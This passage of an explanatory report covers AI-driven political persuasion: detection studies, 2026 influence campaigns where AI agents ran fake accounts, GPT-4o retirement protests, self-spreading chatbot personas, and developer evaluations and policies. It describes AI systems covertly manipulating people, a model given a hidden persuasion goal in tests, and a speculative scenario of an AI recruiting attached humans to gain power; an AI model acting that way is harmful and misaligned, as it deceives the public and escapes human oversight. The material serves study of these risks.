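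AI personas in a forum are harder to ignore than a text from an unknown number because they post among people the reader came to hear from. Readers can avoid the personas by leaving the forum, but they can't stay and ignore only the personas unless they know which accounts are AI.

### Telling an AI from a person

People are often bad at telling an AI from a human in text. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a human and an AI at the same time, then said which was the human. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, they chose it over the real person 73% of the time. They chose Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. They chose each of two weaker systems, one of them a program from the 1960s, less than a quarter of the time, so they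 were not just guessing.

Those judges knew that one of their partners was a machine, whereas people online usually assume that they are talking to a person. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to those conditions. The researchers put 786 people into text chats in groups of three to solve a problem, discuss an ethical dilemma or write something creative, without telling them that some of their teammates were AI agents. When asked afterwards, participants identified 32% of the AI teammates as AI but also misidentified 28% of the humans as AI, a difference that chance could explain.

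Participants suspected teammates who replied fast or sounded scripted, but these signs had little to do with who was an AI. Better signs did exist, because when Yan and colleagues gave features of the conversations to a computer model, it separated humans from AIs very accurately. Participants also rated the AIs slightly lower for humanness and trustworthiness, so they had some faint sense of the difference. But the AI's manner had more effect on trust, with supportive agents scoring 5.6 out of 7 and contrary ones 4.9, while human teammates averaged 5.5.

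Knowing more about AI didn't help people detect it. Yan and colleagues found almost no link between AI literacy test scores and success at detection. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reports that among 284 participants in Jones and Bergen's research, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently improved accuracy.

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. People in group chats told AIs from humans with 72% accuracy. But they knew they were taking a Turing test, and the AIs wrote much longer messages than the humans, which probably gave some of the AIs away. An operator could remove that clue by telling the AIs to write shorter messages.

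Speech and video give people more clues than text does that they are dealing with an AI. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that none of the speech systems it tested could pass for human. Listeners with the least experience of AI were right 64% of the time, compared with 79% for those with the most, so familiarity seems to help with voices even though it doesn't with text. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), 80.5% of people who had a live video call with an AI agent said they realised within ten seconds that it was an AI. They were asked how long it took them to realise, which may have encouraged them to report short times. These results may not last, since AI voices and faces improve with each generation of models.

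Even 72% accuracy would be of little use in a forum where AI is rare. Suppose that 19 of every 1,000 replies come from an AI, roughly the share on Reddit, and that a reader correctly identifies 72% of AI replies and 72% of human ones. The reader will suspect about 14 of the 19 AI replies and about 275 of the 981 human ones, so only about one suspicion in 21 will be right. A reader who ignored every suspected reply would lose more than a quarter of the human replies to avoid 14 from AIs.

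### When people know that it is an AI

With a reliable label, people wouldn't have to guess whether a message came from an AI, but the label would help only if they then gave the message less weight. Participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment and in Fisher and colleagues' experiment knew they were talking to an AI, and it still influenced them. Neither experiment tested the same conversation without the disclosure, so the results show that a lot of persuasion can remain despite a label, but not how much a label removes.

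A label may also become less effective over time, just as resistance to AI wording weakened in Chen and colleagues' mixed groups. A pop-up warning failed in Carrella and colleagues' studies, but this is only suggestive evidence about AI labels because the warning was about the choice of audience and didn't mention AI.

It makes sense that such notices do so little. A sound argument about a nuclear plant is still sound when a machine makes it, and a reader who learns a true fact from a labelled message has no reason to forget it. To correct for a slant, the reader would have to know its direction and rough size, and "An AI wrote this" gives neither. The warning that worked best in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment named the party that the AI supposedly opposed, which at least told people which way to correct.

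General awareness has the same limitation. Johnson, the voter in West Virginia, described ChatGPT as a people pleaser that speaks well of whatever he leans towards, but he kept using it to choose candidates. Batista told NPR that knowing chatbots are agreeable and persuasive isn't enough to protect people. He suggested that voters keep their preferences out of their questions and use a mode without stored history. These steps would make it harder for the chatbot to flatter them, but wouldn't remove a slant that every user gets.

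### Second-hand exposure

Someone who never used AI would still hear from people who do. If 38% of employed adults use chatbots at work, someone with ten colleagues has a more than 99% chance of working with at least one user, assuming the colleagues are a random sample of workers. Those colleagues' emails, summaries and reports may contain unlabelled AI text. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an estimate that between 33% and 46% of crowd workers on one platform used language models for a paid summarising task, for which the client presumably expected human work.

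Opinions spread the same way. Suppose an AI has shifted the views of 5% of people on some question, and a man who avoids AI has 20 regular contacts. If each contact has an independent 5% chance of being one of the shifted people, the chance that at least one of them is shifted is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. That chance would be 18% if the AI had shifted only 1% of people, and 99% if it had shifted 20%.

A person's contacts aren't independent, because people spend time with others like themselves. In an extreme case, all the people whose views have shifted belong to one tenth of a country's subcultures and make up half of the members there, which is still 5% of the population. If everyone's contacts come only from their own subculture, nine people in ten will know nobody whose views have shifted, and the rest will each know roughly ten such people. The middle row of the table shows a milder case,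 in which each person has 15 contacts inside their own subculture and 5 drawn from the whole population.

| Where the 20 contacts come from | Chance of at least one shifted contact | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population | 64% | 8% |
| 15 from own subculture, 5 from the whole population | 30% | 10% |
| Own subculture only | 10% | 10% |

Clustering therefore makes people much more likely to avoid second-hand exposure by luck, but slightly raises the chance of hearing the view from several people. For views that spread only when people hear them from more than one source, the last column matters most, and the 64% is a misleading measure of the danger. But the minority inside the affected subcultures would have to leave their own friends to get away from the influence.

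Having a friend whose opinion has shifted also doesn't mean the man will be persuaded, because the friend may never mention the subject. If one in four such friends would raise it with him in a given year, the chance that he hears about it from any of them falls from 64% to 22% in the independent case. The shift can also be small, and a friend whose support for the plant has dropped from 50 to 48 will probably say much the same about it as before. How far opinions then spread depends on the social multiplier, which nobody has measured for political views that began with an AI.

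AI influence that arrives through friends and family is harder to refuse than other kinds. People can't ask their friends to leave out whatever came from a chatbot, since the friends may not know themselves. A woman who has absorbed doubts from her AI assistant over several years experiences them as her own opinion, and her sister hears them that way too, without any label that the assistant's original answer carried.

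### How much of this is really unavoidable

Most of these figures count contact with any kind of AI, but the larger argument depends on contact with AI that pushes people in one direction. An American who uses ChatGPT, reads Google's summaries and gets texts from both political parties is exposed to several operators with different aims, whose influences may partly cancel out. The concern is greater if many of these products run on one company's models, or if different companies' models share a slant because they were trained on similar text.

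People's reading time also limits exposure, because it doesn't grow when software writes more posts. Exposure therefore depends on AI's share of the posts people see. Averages can mislead here too, because a few heavy users may do most of the reading. For example, a small group of Twitter users accounted for most of the exposure to Russia's 2016 campaign on the site. If AI posts reach people just as unevenly, a typical person may see far fewer of them than the totals suggest.

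For most people, then, assistants and campaign texts are the easiest to refuse. Half of American adults don't use assistants, and nearly everyone ignores campaign texts. Assistants are becoming harder to give up for employees whose colleagues rely on them and for voters with no other source on local candidates, but even these people can switch providers or ask a second assistant.

AI in search and feeds is harder to escape. People can skip any one summary or post, but hardly anyone will skip them all for years. Undetected personas and second-hand influence are the hardest to escape, because people can't recognise them reliably and the only sure way to avoid them is to leave the forum or give up the friends. These two are the most like the lead in petrol. An AI also has the least control over what people finally hear through them, since a persona has to compete with real members and a friend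 passes on only what she remembers, believes and thinks worth saying.

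## What has been observed so far

In 2026 several operators used AI to do much of the work of running fake accounts. Investigators counted accounts, posts and sometimes views, but seldom found many real readers. Hardly anyone has measured whether such campaigns changed people's opinions.

A campaign can do well on output, views or engagement and badly on the other two. Output is what the operator publishes. Views count how often a post appears on a screen, and software can inflate them. Engagement means likes, replies and shares, some of which may come from the operator's own accounts. None of these figures measures whether anyone changed their mind. Finding that out requires comparing people who saw the posts with similar people who didn't.

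### The 2016 campaign on Twitter

The best-studied campaign predates chatbots. In 2016, staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, posed as Americans on Twitter and posted about the presidential election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) compares answers from repeated surveys of nearly 1,500 Americans with the posts that could have appeared in their feeds.

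1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure. On average, each of them saw about 230 times as many of the agency's posts as each of the other users did. The heavily exposed users were mostly strong Republicans, who already opposed the candidate that the agency attacked. Users saw far more posts from news organisations and American politicians than from the agency. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

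The study covered only Twitter, although the agency was also active on Facebook and Instagram, and the researchers did not randomly assign who saw the posts. Still, it is one of very few studies of a real campaign to have measured opinions, so it provides a baseline for later studies. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits this campaign faced, and later campaigns offer some early evidence on whether it does.

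### The first AI-assisted campaigns

In July 2024 the US Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two domains and searched 968 accounts on X. According to the department, the Russian state broadcaster RT had developed the network of accounts and Russia's Federal Security Service operated it. They used AI to invent profiles, many of people supposedly living in the United States. X suspended the remaining accounts.

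OpenAI had published its first report on covert influence operations two months earlier. Ben Nimmo, one of its investigators, said AI helped operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution. He told reporters that operators without a credible way to get content to people would "struggle getting it across" (Michigan Public, 2024).

### Accounts run by AI agents

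By 2026 AI was setting up fake accounts as well as writing posts. *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that traced thousands of fake accounts to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. The groups and firms had used freely downloadable Chinese models to build agents, which are programs that can operate software and carry out a series of tasks without constant instructions. The agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events. American officials said this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

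One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, bought 10,000 accounts and had agents built on a DeepSeek model run them. Only about 1,000 worked, and these posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, denied that the company runs influence campaigns. He described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and said the agents' comments had not boosted engagement much.

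Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but also with an attempt to make arguments angrier. In either case, the accounts would do little to move average opinion, because messages for and against Netanyahu would partly cancel out. Sellek's report of poor results is plausible, but a company that denies trying to influence anyone has a reason to play down its success.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had already reported a "technically significant development" in August. According to The Jerusalem Post, which quotes Meta, the company had found malicious operators embedding AI in automated systems that could produce, adapt and distribute content with little human help. This finding does not show how many people the systems reached.

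These cases may still be unusual. Two Six Technologies, a company that tracks manipulation online, found that Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts halved their posts on X between 2024 and 2026. The number of such accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and the company saw no wide use of agents to create new ones. It thinks operators are probably using AI to write better posts rather than more of them. But investigators can count only the accounts they recognise, so if AI had helped some accounts pass as human, those accounts would be missing from the count and the campaigns would appear to have shrunk.

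### Account removals and the data-centre campaigns

Platforms often announce how many accounts they have removed. In August 2026 X reported a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Of these, 200 (about one in a thousand) were posting against AI data centres in the United States, complaining about electricity prices and strain on the grid. X did not report how many people saw these posts or what the other accounts were doing (TechRadar, *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, 2026). The total therefore does not measure the size of the political campaign known to have used the farm.

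OpenAI had found a similar campaign in June and named it "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators used ChatGPT to write criticism of data centres, but OpenAI found no evidence that it spread meaningfully beyond their own activity.

In November, American voters approved most of the local measures to restrict data centres, including 21 in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). The operators wanted this result, but it is poor evidence that they caused it. Many Americans were already worried about their bills, which is why the operators chose the subject, so the measures might have passed without the campaign.

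### Inflated views

Matryoshka, a Russian operation also known as Operation Overload, shows why view counts need checking. From September 2026 it posted AI-generated videos on X about Democratic candidates and celebrities, some with the logos of real news channels. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* (2026) describes Bloomberg's analysis of 130 of the operation's videos and fake newspaper pages. A post's views could climb to 200,000 within an hour and then stop rising. One video about Senator Amy Klobuchar had 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts.

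Posts that people really watch do not usually show this pattern. Most of the accounts had only a few followers and had been inactive for years. Researchers concluded that somebody had inflated the figures. High counts may be meant to make a video look popular to viewers, which would be a crude form of synthetic consensus, or to impress whoever pays for the operation.

X suspended 80% of the accounts that Bloomberg had linked to the midterm videos, and removed ten more after Bloomberg contacted the company. On 14 October X reported suspending more than 13,000 accounts with suspected links to Iranian, Russian and Chinese operations. Suspensions interrupt the Matryoshka operation but do not end it, because new accounts keep appearing.

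### Fake journalists and unwitting researchers

The campaigns that spread furthest in 2026 relied on real people and established publications. OpenAI described two of them on 8 October in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026). "Dark Clark" came from Russia and operated in Latin America, and "Bogus Bylines" came from Iran.

OpenAI rates such operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020 and the Brookings Institution published. An operation in category 1 stays within one community on one platform, and one in category 2 or 3 spreads to more communities or platforms. In category 4 the message reaches other media, such as newspapers, and in category 5 politicians or celebrities repeat it or respond to it. In category 6 it leads to a policy change or a call for violence.

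The table gives OpenAI's ratings. The Record reported those for 2024, Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026) reported those for the Burke Institute, and Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* (2026) reported those for the October cases.

| OpenAI's report | Operation | Category | Evidence of reach |
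|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | All those in its first report | 2 or lower | Little |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute, promoted by Russian accounts | Low 3 | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines, comments on social media | 2 | Mostly single- or double-digit likes, views and replies |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines, articles | 4 | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
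| October 2026 | Dark Clark | 5 | Public comments by politicians in several countries |

The two ratings for Bogus Bylines are for work by the same operators in the same period. The operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, then pitched them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that one outlet that published the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators' comments on social media got little attention, much of it from their own accounts. Placing articles in outlets that already had an audience worked far better than trying to build one, although follower numbers don't measure how many people read the articles.

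Dark Clark went further by running an organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The operators posed as an invented director, Mia Clark, to recruit local researchers, and paid their salaries. The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation attempt* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered this the most complex front it had disrupted in two and a half years.

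The operation also made fake recordings. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, it circulated audio in which a water-company employee supposedly said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off La Paz's water. The government denied this, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026). In Peru, the operators posed as education officials and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as Nazi. The operators said that some schools complied. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that OpenAI confirmed that press articles about the events had appeared, and that one drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

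A denial shows that officials took a rumour seriously enough to answer it, but not how many Bolivians believed the recording or whether those who did changed their view of the government. An operation could reach category 5 without persuading any voters, because the scale is based on who repeated or answered a message. Some of the evidence also came from reports that the operators wrote for their superiors, who presumably wanted good news. OpenAI could not confirm all the claims, and found that the operators had asked its models for incidents they could take credit for. The Iranian operators used a misleading calculation to measure their results on social media.

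AI played a modest part in both operations, translating, editing, writing scripts and drafting internal reports. OpenAI thought their most striking feature was how closely they resembled complex operations from before AI. The main advantage of both was that journalists, teachers and researchers passed on the message in good faith, and readers had more reason to trust these people than an unknown account.

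### What happened in the midterms

Researchers expected the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 to be a severe test. A senior congressman who had seen a classified assessment described "a pretty robust influence environment" (Matishak, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, 2026). But activity did not surge around election day, and American agencies judged the foreign efforts minimal overall, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026). Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles.

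Russia may also have had other priorities. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, published more than 150,000 posts on X and targeted the American, Israeli and French elections at once. A *New York Times* summary in Homeland Security News Wire (2026) suggests that the Kremlin may have been more interested in France's elections the following spring.

Domestic campaigns used AI openly and spent much more. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 AI-generated adverts backed by more than $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of them, but Democrats won by a landslide. Many adverts showed scenes too absurd to believe, which may have made voters feel manipulated. The result doesn't show that the adverts failed, because Republicans might have lost by more without them.

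The same problem applies to foreign influence. Someone who persuaded one voter in 500 to switch sides would have changed the margin by 0.4 percentage points, which nobody would notice in a landslide. Official findings don't settle the question. Matishak's *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (2026) describes a classified assessment that no foreign country successfully interfered in the 2024 election. But American agencies usually reserve "interference" for tampering with the voting process, and the same assessment found that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns.

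### Why the measured effects are small

Most covert campaigns fail because few people see their posts. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations are likely to fail for this reason, but can have more impact if influencers or politicians share their content. Currier (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on hundreds of accounts that feature AI-generated pro-Trump influencers. The president reposted content from at least one of them.

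The posts that reach people also compete with everything else in their feeds. In 2016 the competition included news organisations and politicians with much larger followings. In 2026 voters were also seeing AI-generated adverts, campaign texts and other countries' propaganda, some of which supported the opposite side. Posts also tend to reach people who already agree with them, because those people follow the accounts that share them.

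People may also have become more suspicious. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that opposes most regulation of AI, says voters are "quite discerning". This could be part of the explanation, but a quiet election does not prove it. The Matryoshka video about Klobuchar got only two likes, but if hardly any people saw it, that is not evidence of how discerning they are.

Finally, an effect could be real but too small or slow for researchers to detect. Suppose opinion ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a survey compares 750 people who saw a campaign with 750 who didn't. The true difference would need to be about 3.6 points for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. If the researchers also had earlier ratings that closely predicted the later ones (a correlation of 0.8), a little over 2 points would be enough. A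 survey of this size would probably miss the 1.9-point lasting effect of a single conversation with the newer AI models.

Slow influence is even harder to detect. If an assistant shifted its users' ratings by 0.1 points a month, the total after six months would be only 0.6 points. Even with participants' earlier ratings, a study would need around 10,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. After six years the shift would exceed 7 points, but by then researchers might struggle to find a comparison group of similar people who had never used such an assistant.

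Comparisons between individuals also miss influence that people pass on to each other. In the earlier example with a social multiplier of 2, a survey would show the 3-point gap between the people the AI persuaded and everyone else, but not the 0.9 points that both groups gained. To measure the whole effect, researchers would have to compare entire communities, and no published study of a covert AI campaign seems to have done so.

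The findings rule out large, quick changes of opinion from the campaigns that researchers have studied. Small or slow changes remain possible, but this evidence does not show that they occurred.

### Users who organised to keep GPT-4o

The clearest case of people acting together because of their feelings about an AI had no covert operator behind it. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older and notably warm model, from ChatGPT's model choices. Some users wrote that they had lost a friend. They gathered under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. Users petitioned and protested again, but OpenAI went ahead in February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that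 share could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

*"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the first protest. Some posters relied on GPT-4o for work, while others were attached to it as a companion. Lai concluded that the loss of choice helped turn separate complaints into a joint protest about users' rights. If so, much of the feeling came from attachment, but a decision by OpenAI gave people a shared grievance and an occasion to act.

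The GPT-4o protests show that people who each have a private relationship with the same AI can find one another and put pressure on a company. They are weak evidence that an operator could direct such people. The users wanted to keep something they valued, as customers do when a broadcaster cancels a favourite programme, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o prompted them to organise. A study of protest posts also leaves out attached users who did nothing, so we can't use it to estimate how often attachment leads to action. Users who are loyal to a model also may not accept its views on other issues, such as a nuclear plant.

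One reader's comment on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes how such loyalty might become dangerous. In this scenario, several capable people grow attached to an AI that is likeable but not especially clever. The AI brings together these people, who would not otherwise cooperate, to work on tasks that increase its power, such as winning over a politician. But the commenter also noticed that the engineers and security experts who would be most useful to the AI seemed surprisingly resistant to attachment. This is a personal impression, and there are no good figures to support or contradict it.

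### Chatbot personas that users passed on

Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) collects public posts by people whose chatbots, most often GPT-4o, had taken on a mystical persona fascinated by spirals. Some of them posted texts that others could paste into their own chatbots to produce a similar persona. Some saved material to preserve their chatbot's persona through a change of model, and some argued publicly for AI rights.

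A persona can spread without anyone planning it if it leads its user to publish a text that produces a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Whether it keeps spreading depends on how many new users each existing user brings in on average. With an average of 0.5, a group of 1,000 users would lead to about 1,000 more in total before the spread died out. With an average above 1, the number of users would keep growing until few receptive people were left. Nobody has measured this average. An update to the model could stop the spread at once by changing how the chatbot responds to the text.

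Lopez's evidence comes from people who chose to post, so it doesn't establish how common the pattern is. The persona's influence is also hard to separate from the user's own interests, since someone drawn to mysticism may prompt a chatbot towards it and then enjoy the result. Similar texts may have been produced independently, because copies of the same model tend to write alike when users ask similar things.

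*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites people with "AI psychosis" as clear evidence that existing AI systems can manipulate humans, because some of these people act in the interest of an AI, or of a persona that replicates, at great cost to themselves. It concedes that they are probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that smarter models will affect more of the population. The cases show that a chatbot can be part of a serious change in someone's behaviour, but not that it could produce such a change in a person its operator chose, which a campaign would need.

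### Whether societies push back

The essay grew out of an argument with a friend who thought societies would resist a superhumanly persuasive AI. He believed power works something like an efficient market, in which any new advantage soon attracts rivals. He also argued that an attacker can take over a computer suddenly, while people notice strange events, grow wary and retaliate.

The record since 2016 fits this view fairly well. Journalists and specialist firms now look for covert campaigns, and companies ban the accounts they find. Political campaigns have made texting less effective by overusing it. In the midterms, crude AI adverts may have repelled the people they were meant to persuade. Rivalry could also limit any one persuader's influence. Another comment on the essay suggests that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power, and power would end up more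 evenly spread.

The essay responds that such resistance has failed before. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte all gained enormous power in societies that had strong reasons to resist them. An AI could do the same through human proxies, backing many of them and concentrating on those who made progress. Lenin failed for years until war created an opportunity, and an AI could also wait for an opportunity. The essay also argues that AI will itself cause crises, for instance through unemployment, that make a stable society easier to overturn.

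These examples are good evidence that societies don't always correct themselves in time, but weaker evidence about persuasion. Bonaparte had an army, and Lenin and Hitler had disciplined parties and used violence, so their careers show what persuasion can do when combined with force. They are also a few successes among a great many people with similar ambitions. The essay acknowledges this and argues that an AI could back many proxies at once, but rivals and governments would be watching for the ones who did well.

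The two sides draw on different circumstances. The campaigns of 2026 were mostly visible and clumsy, and their best-documented failures came in a country with a free press and an election whose result matched the polls. Resistance should be strong there. It would probably be weaker in a war or an economic collapse, when people badly want someone to trust. It would also be weaker against influence nobody notices, because a voter can't become wary of an assistant that has been right about everything she could check.

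Pushing back also has drawbacks. Ahmed warned that the existence of fakes lets people dismiss real evidence as invented, and he considers the slow loss of trust in institutions a bigger threat than changed votes. A public that learned to disbelieve everything would be hard for both operators and honest sources to persuade.

### Long relationships combined with coordination

No publicly known case combines years of private conversation with a coordinated effort to change opinion. Several have some of the parts.

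GoLaxy, a Chinese company, comes closest to combining personal knowledge of people with coordinated influence. Internal documents leaked to researchers at Vanderbilt University describe using AI to mine people's social media profiles and create personas whose messages adapt in real time. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the company seemed to be building operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The documents may exaggerate what the product can do, and they do not measure anyone's opinions. Mining a profile also differs from knowing someone through years of conversation.

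Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines involved lasting relationships. Mia Clark employed people, and the invented journalists placed articles for 15 months. But these were working relationships with a few researchers and editors, whose help the operators needed to reach everyone else. Human operators managed the relationships and used AI as an assistant.

The GPT-4o users had long private relationships with the chatbot and acted together, but apparently no operator directed them towards an aim. The owner of Grok, another popular chatbot, changed the answers it gave to everyone at once, although nobody has shown that the changes used information Grok had about individual users.

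The combination may be missing from the record because it is difficult, because nobody has wanted it enough, or because it has gone undetected. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some influence attempts come to light much later and that their targets have reasons to keep quiet. Investigators found the campaigns of 2026 mainly through public posts, leaked documents and the records of companies whose tools the operators used. If a maker slanted its own assistant, most of the evidence would be in private conversations and in records that only the maker could open.

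## What could limit it

Interventions could target each factor in the formula for a community's total shift. Developers can make a model less persuasive, which lowers *d*, or stop it from favouring one side, which lowers *a*. Platforms can remove personas that work together, and lawmakers can make AI easier to recognise or refuse. Communities can pass on less of what reaches them. Most of these measures already exist in some form, but hardly anyone has tested whether they reduce influence.

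### Testing a model before release

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind, is the most detailed test of manipulation. It covers nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. One version had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Another had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A control group instead read cards that favoured one side, so the results show the effect of a conversation beyond that of one-sided text.

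In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had been told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it hadn't. Both versions changed more minds than the cards, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of mind, although the researchers did not adjust for the number of correlations they tested. A developer could therefore train a model to avoid every tactic on the list, and it could still be very persuasive. This fits the evidence that AI persuades mainly by making many claims.

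A model that passes in one setting may fail in another. Akbulut and colleagues found the largest effects on investments and the smallest on health, and results in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind has released its materials so that others can repeat the studies, and that it plans to test audio, video and agents. But each full round needs thousands of paid participants, which is a lot for a company that releases several models a year.

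Testing whether a model will help an operator at all is easier. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports on simulated conversations in which a user tries step by step to get help with an influence operation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 94% of the time. But an operator can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 71%. Repeated attempts would also give Anthropic's monitoring more chances to detect the operator.

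Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run a whole campaign by themselves. With safeguards on, the latest models refused nearly every task. With safeguards removed, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, though the company thought they would still need substantial human direction. All these figures come from Anthropic itself. Schroeder and colleagues want leading models to take standardised persuasion tests, with the scores published before release, which would at least allow comparisons between companies.

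### What the developers have committed to

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. The developers disagree about whether to include persuasion.

OpenAI included persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework, alongside cyber-attacks, weapons and autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. It dropped the category in April 2025, when its recent models had reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its description of how models should behave), its limits on political use and its investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

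The change matters because a tracked risk can hold up a release, whereas an investigation starts after someone has misused the product. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, but in response to a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks. OpenAI has also signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories agree to assess risks including harmful manipulation.

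Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a manipulation threshold in September 2025. Under its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

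Slow harm is easier to respond to if somebody notices it, but influence through long relationships might go unnoticed, which weakens the case for relying on social defences. Google DeepMind's lower thresholds, for harm that is significant but not severe, don't yet cover manipulation. The company's framework also allows a release partly on the ground that rival models are equally capable and have few safeguards, so one careless developer can lower the standard for others.

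The manipulation threshold in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework concerns misuse of the model. The company judges that background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with misuse by insiders, but these can't stop an owner from slanting the assistant. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

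### Rules for customers

Usage policies set out what customers may do with a model. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits automated campaign texts, chatbots that talk to voters, fake grassroots comments and the use of OpenAI's models to choose which voter gets which message. It also prohibits individualised messages, even if a person checks each one. A candidate may still use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will deliver. OpenAI also keeps political adverts off its platform, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026*.

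These rules target the scale and automation that a coordinated effort needs. But OpenAI defines campaigning as advocacy for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, so a long effort to turn people against nuclear power might not count if no vote is planned. OpenAI does separately forbid using its services to manipulate or deceive people.

Before the 2024 elections, Anthropic banned all use of its models for campaigning and lobbying. The company says its policy now forbids deceptive campaigns and fake content meant to influence politics, but that its tests treat writing campaign material as a legitimate request. A campaign that can't run a voter chatbot on one company's model may therefore find another company that allows it.

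Policies also depend on enforcement. OpenAI caught the Russian and Iranian fronts because the operators used ChatGPT and left records, but by then the invented journalists had been placing articles for 15 months.

### Auditing an assistant for slant

Auditors test a model for political bias, intended or not, usually by sending it matching requests from opposite sides and comparing the replies. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for a tax cut and one grudging sentence against it scores badly. Anthropic reports scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 on a test of this kind, and has published the method and questions so that outsiders can check.

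Testing for equal treatment does not measure accuracy, because a model could argue both sides of a factual question equally well and leave users less informed than before. A model could also pass the test when asked to argue each side but favour one side when it chooses facts for a morning briefing. Testers therefore need to include ordinary requests for help, such as the budget task in which slanted models changed people's spending plans.

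Audits also have to be repeated, because an owner can change a system prompt in minutes. Companies could keep a dated record of every change to the prompt and to the list of trusted sources, and let outside auditors inspect it. This would cost little compared with training a model, and it would have made the changes to Grok easier to trace.

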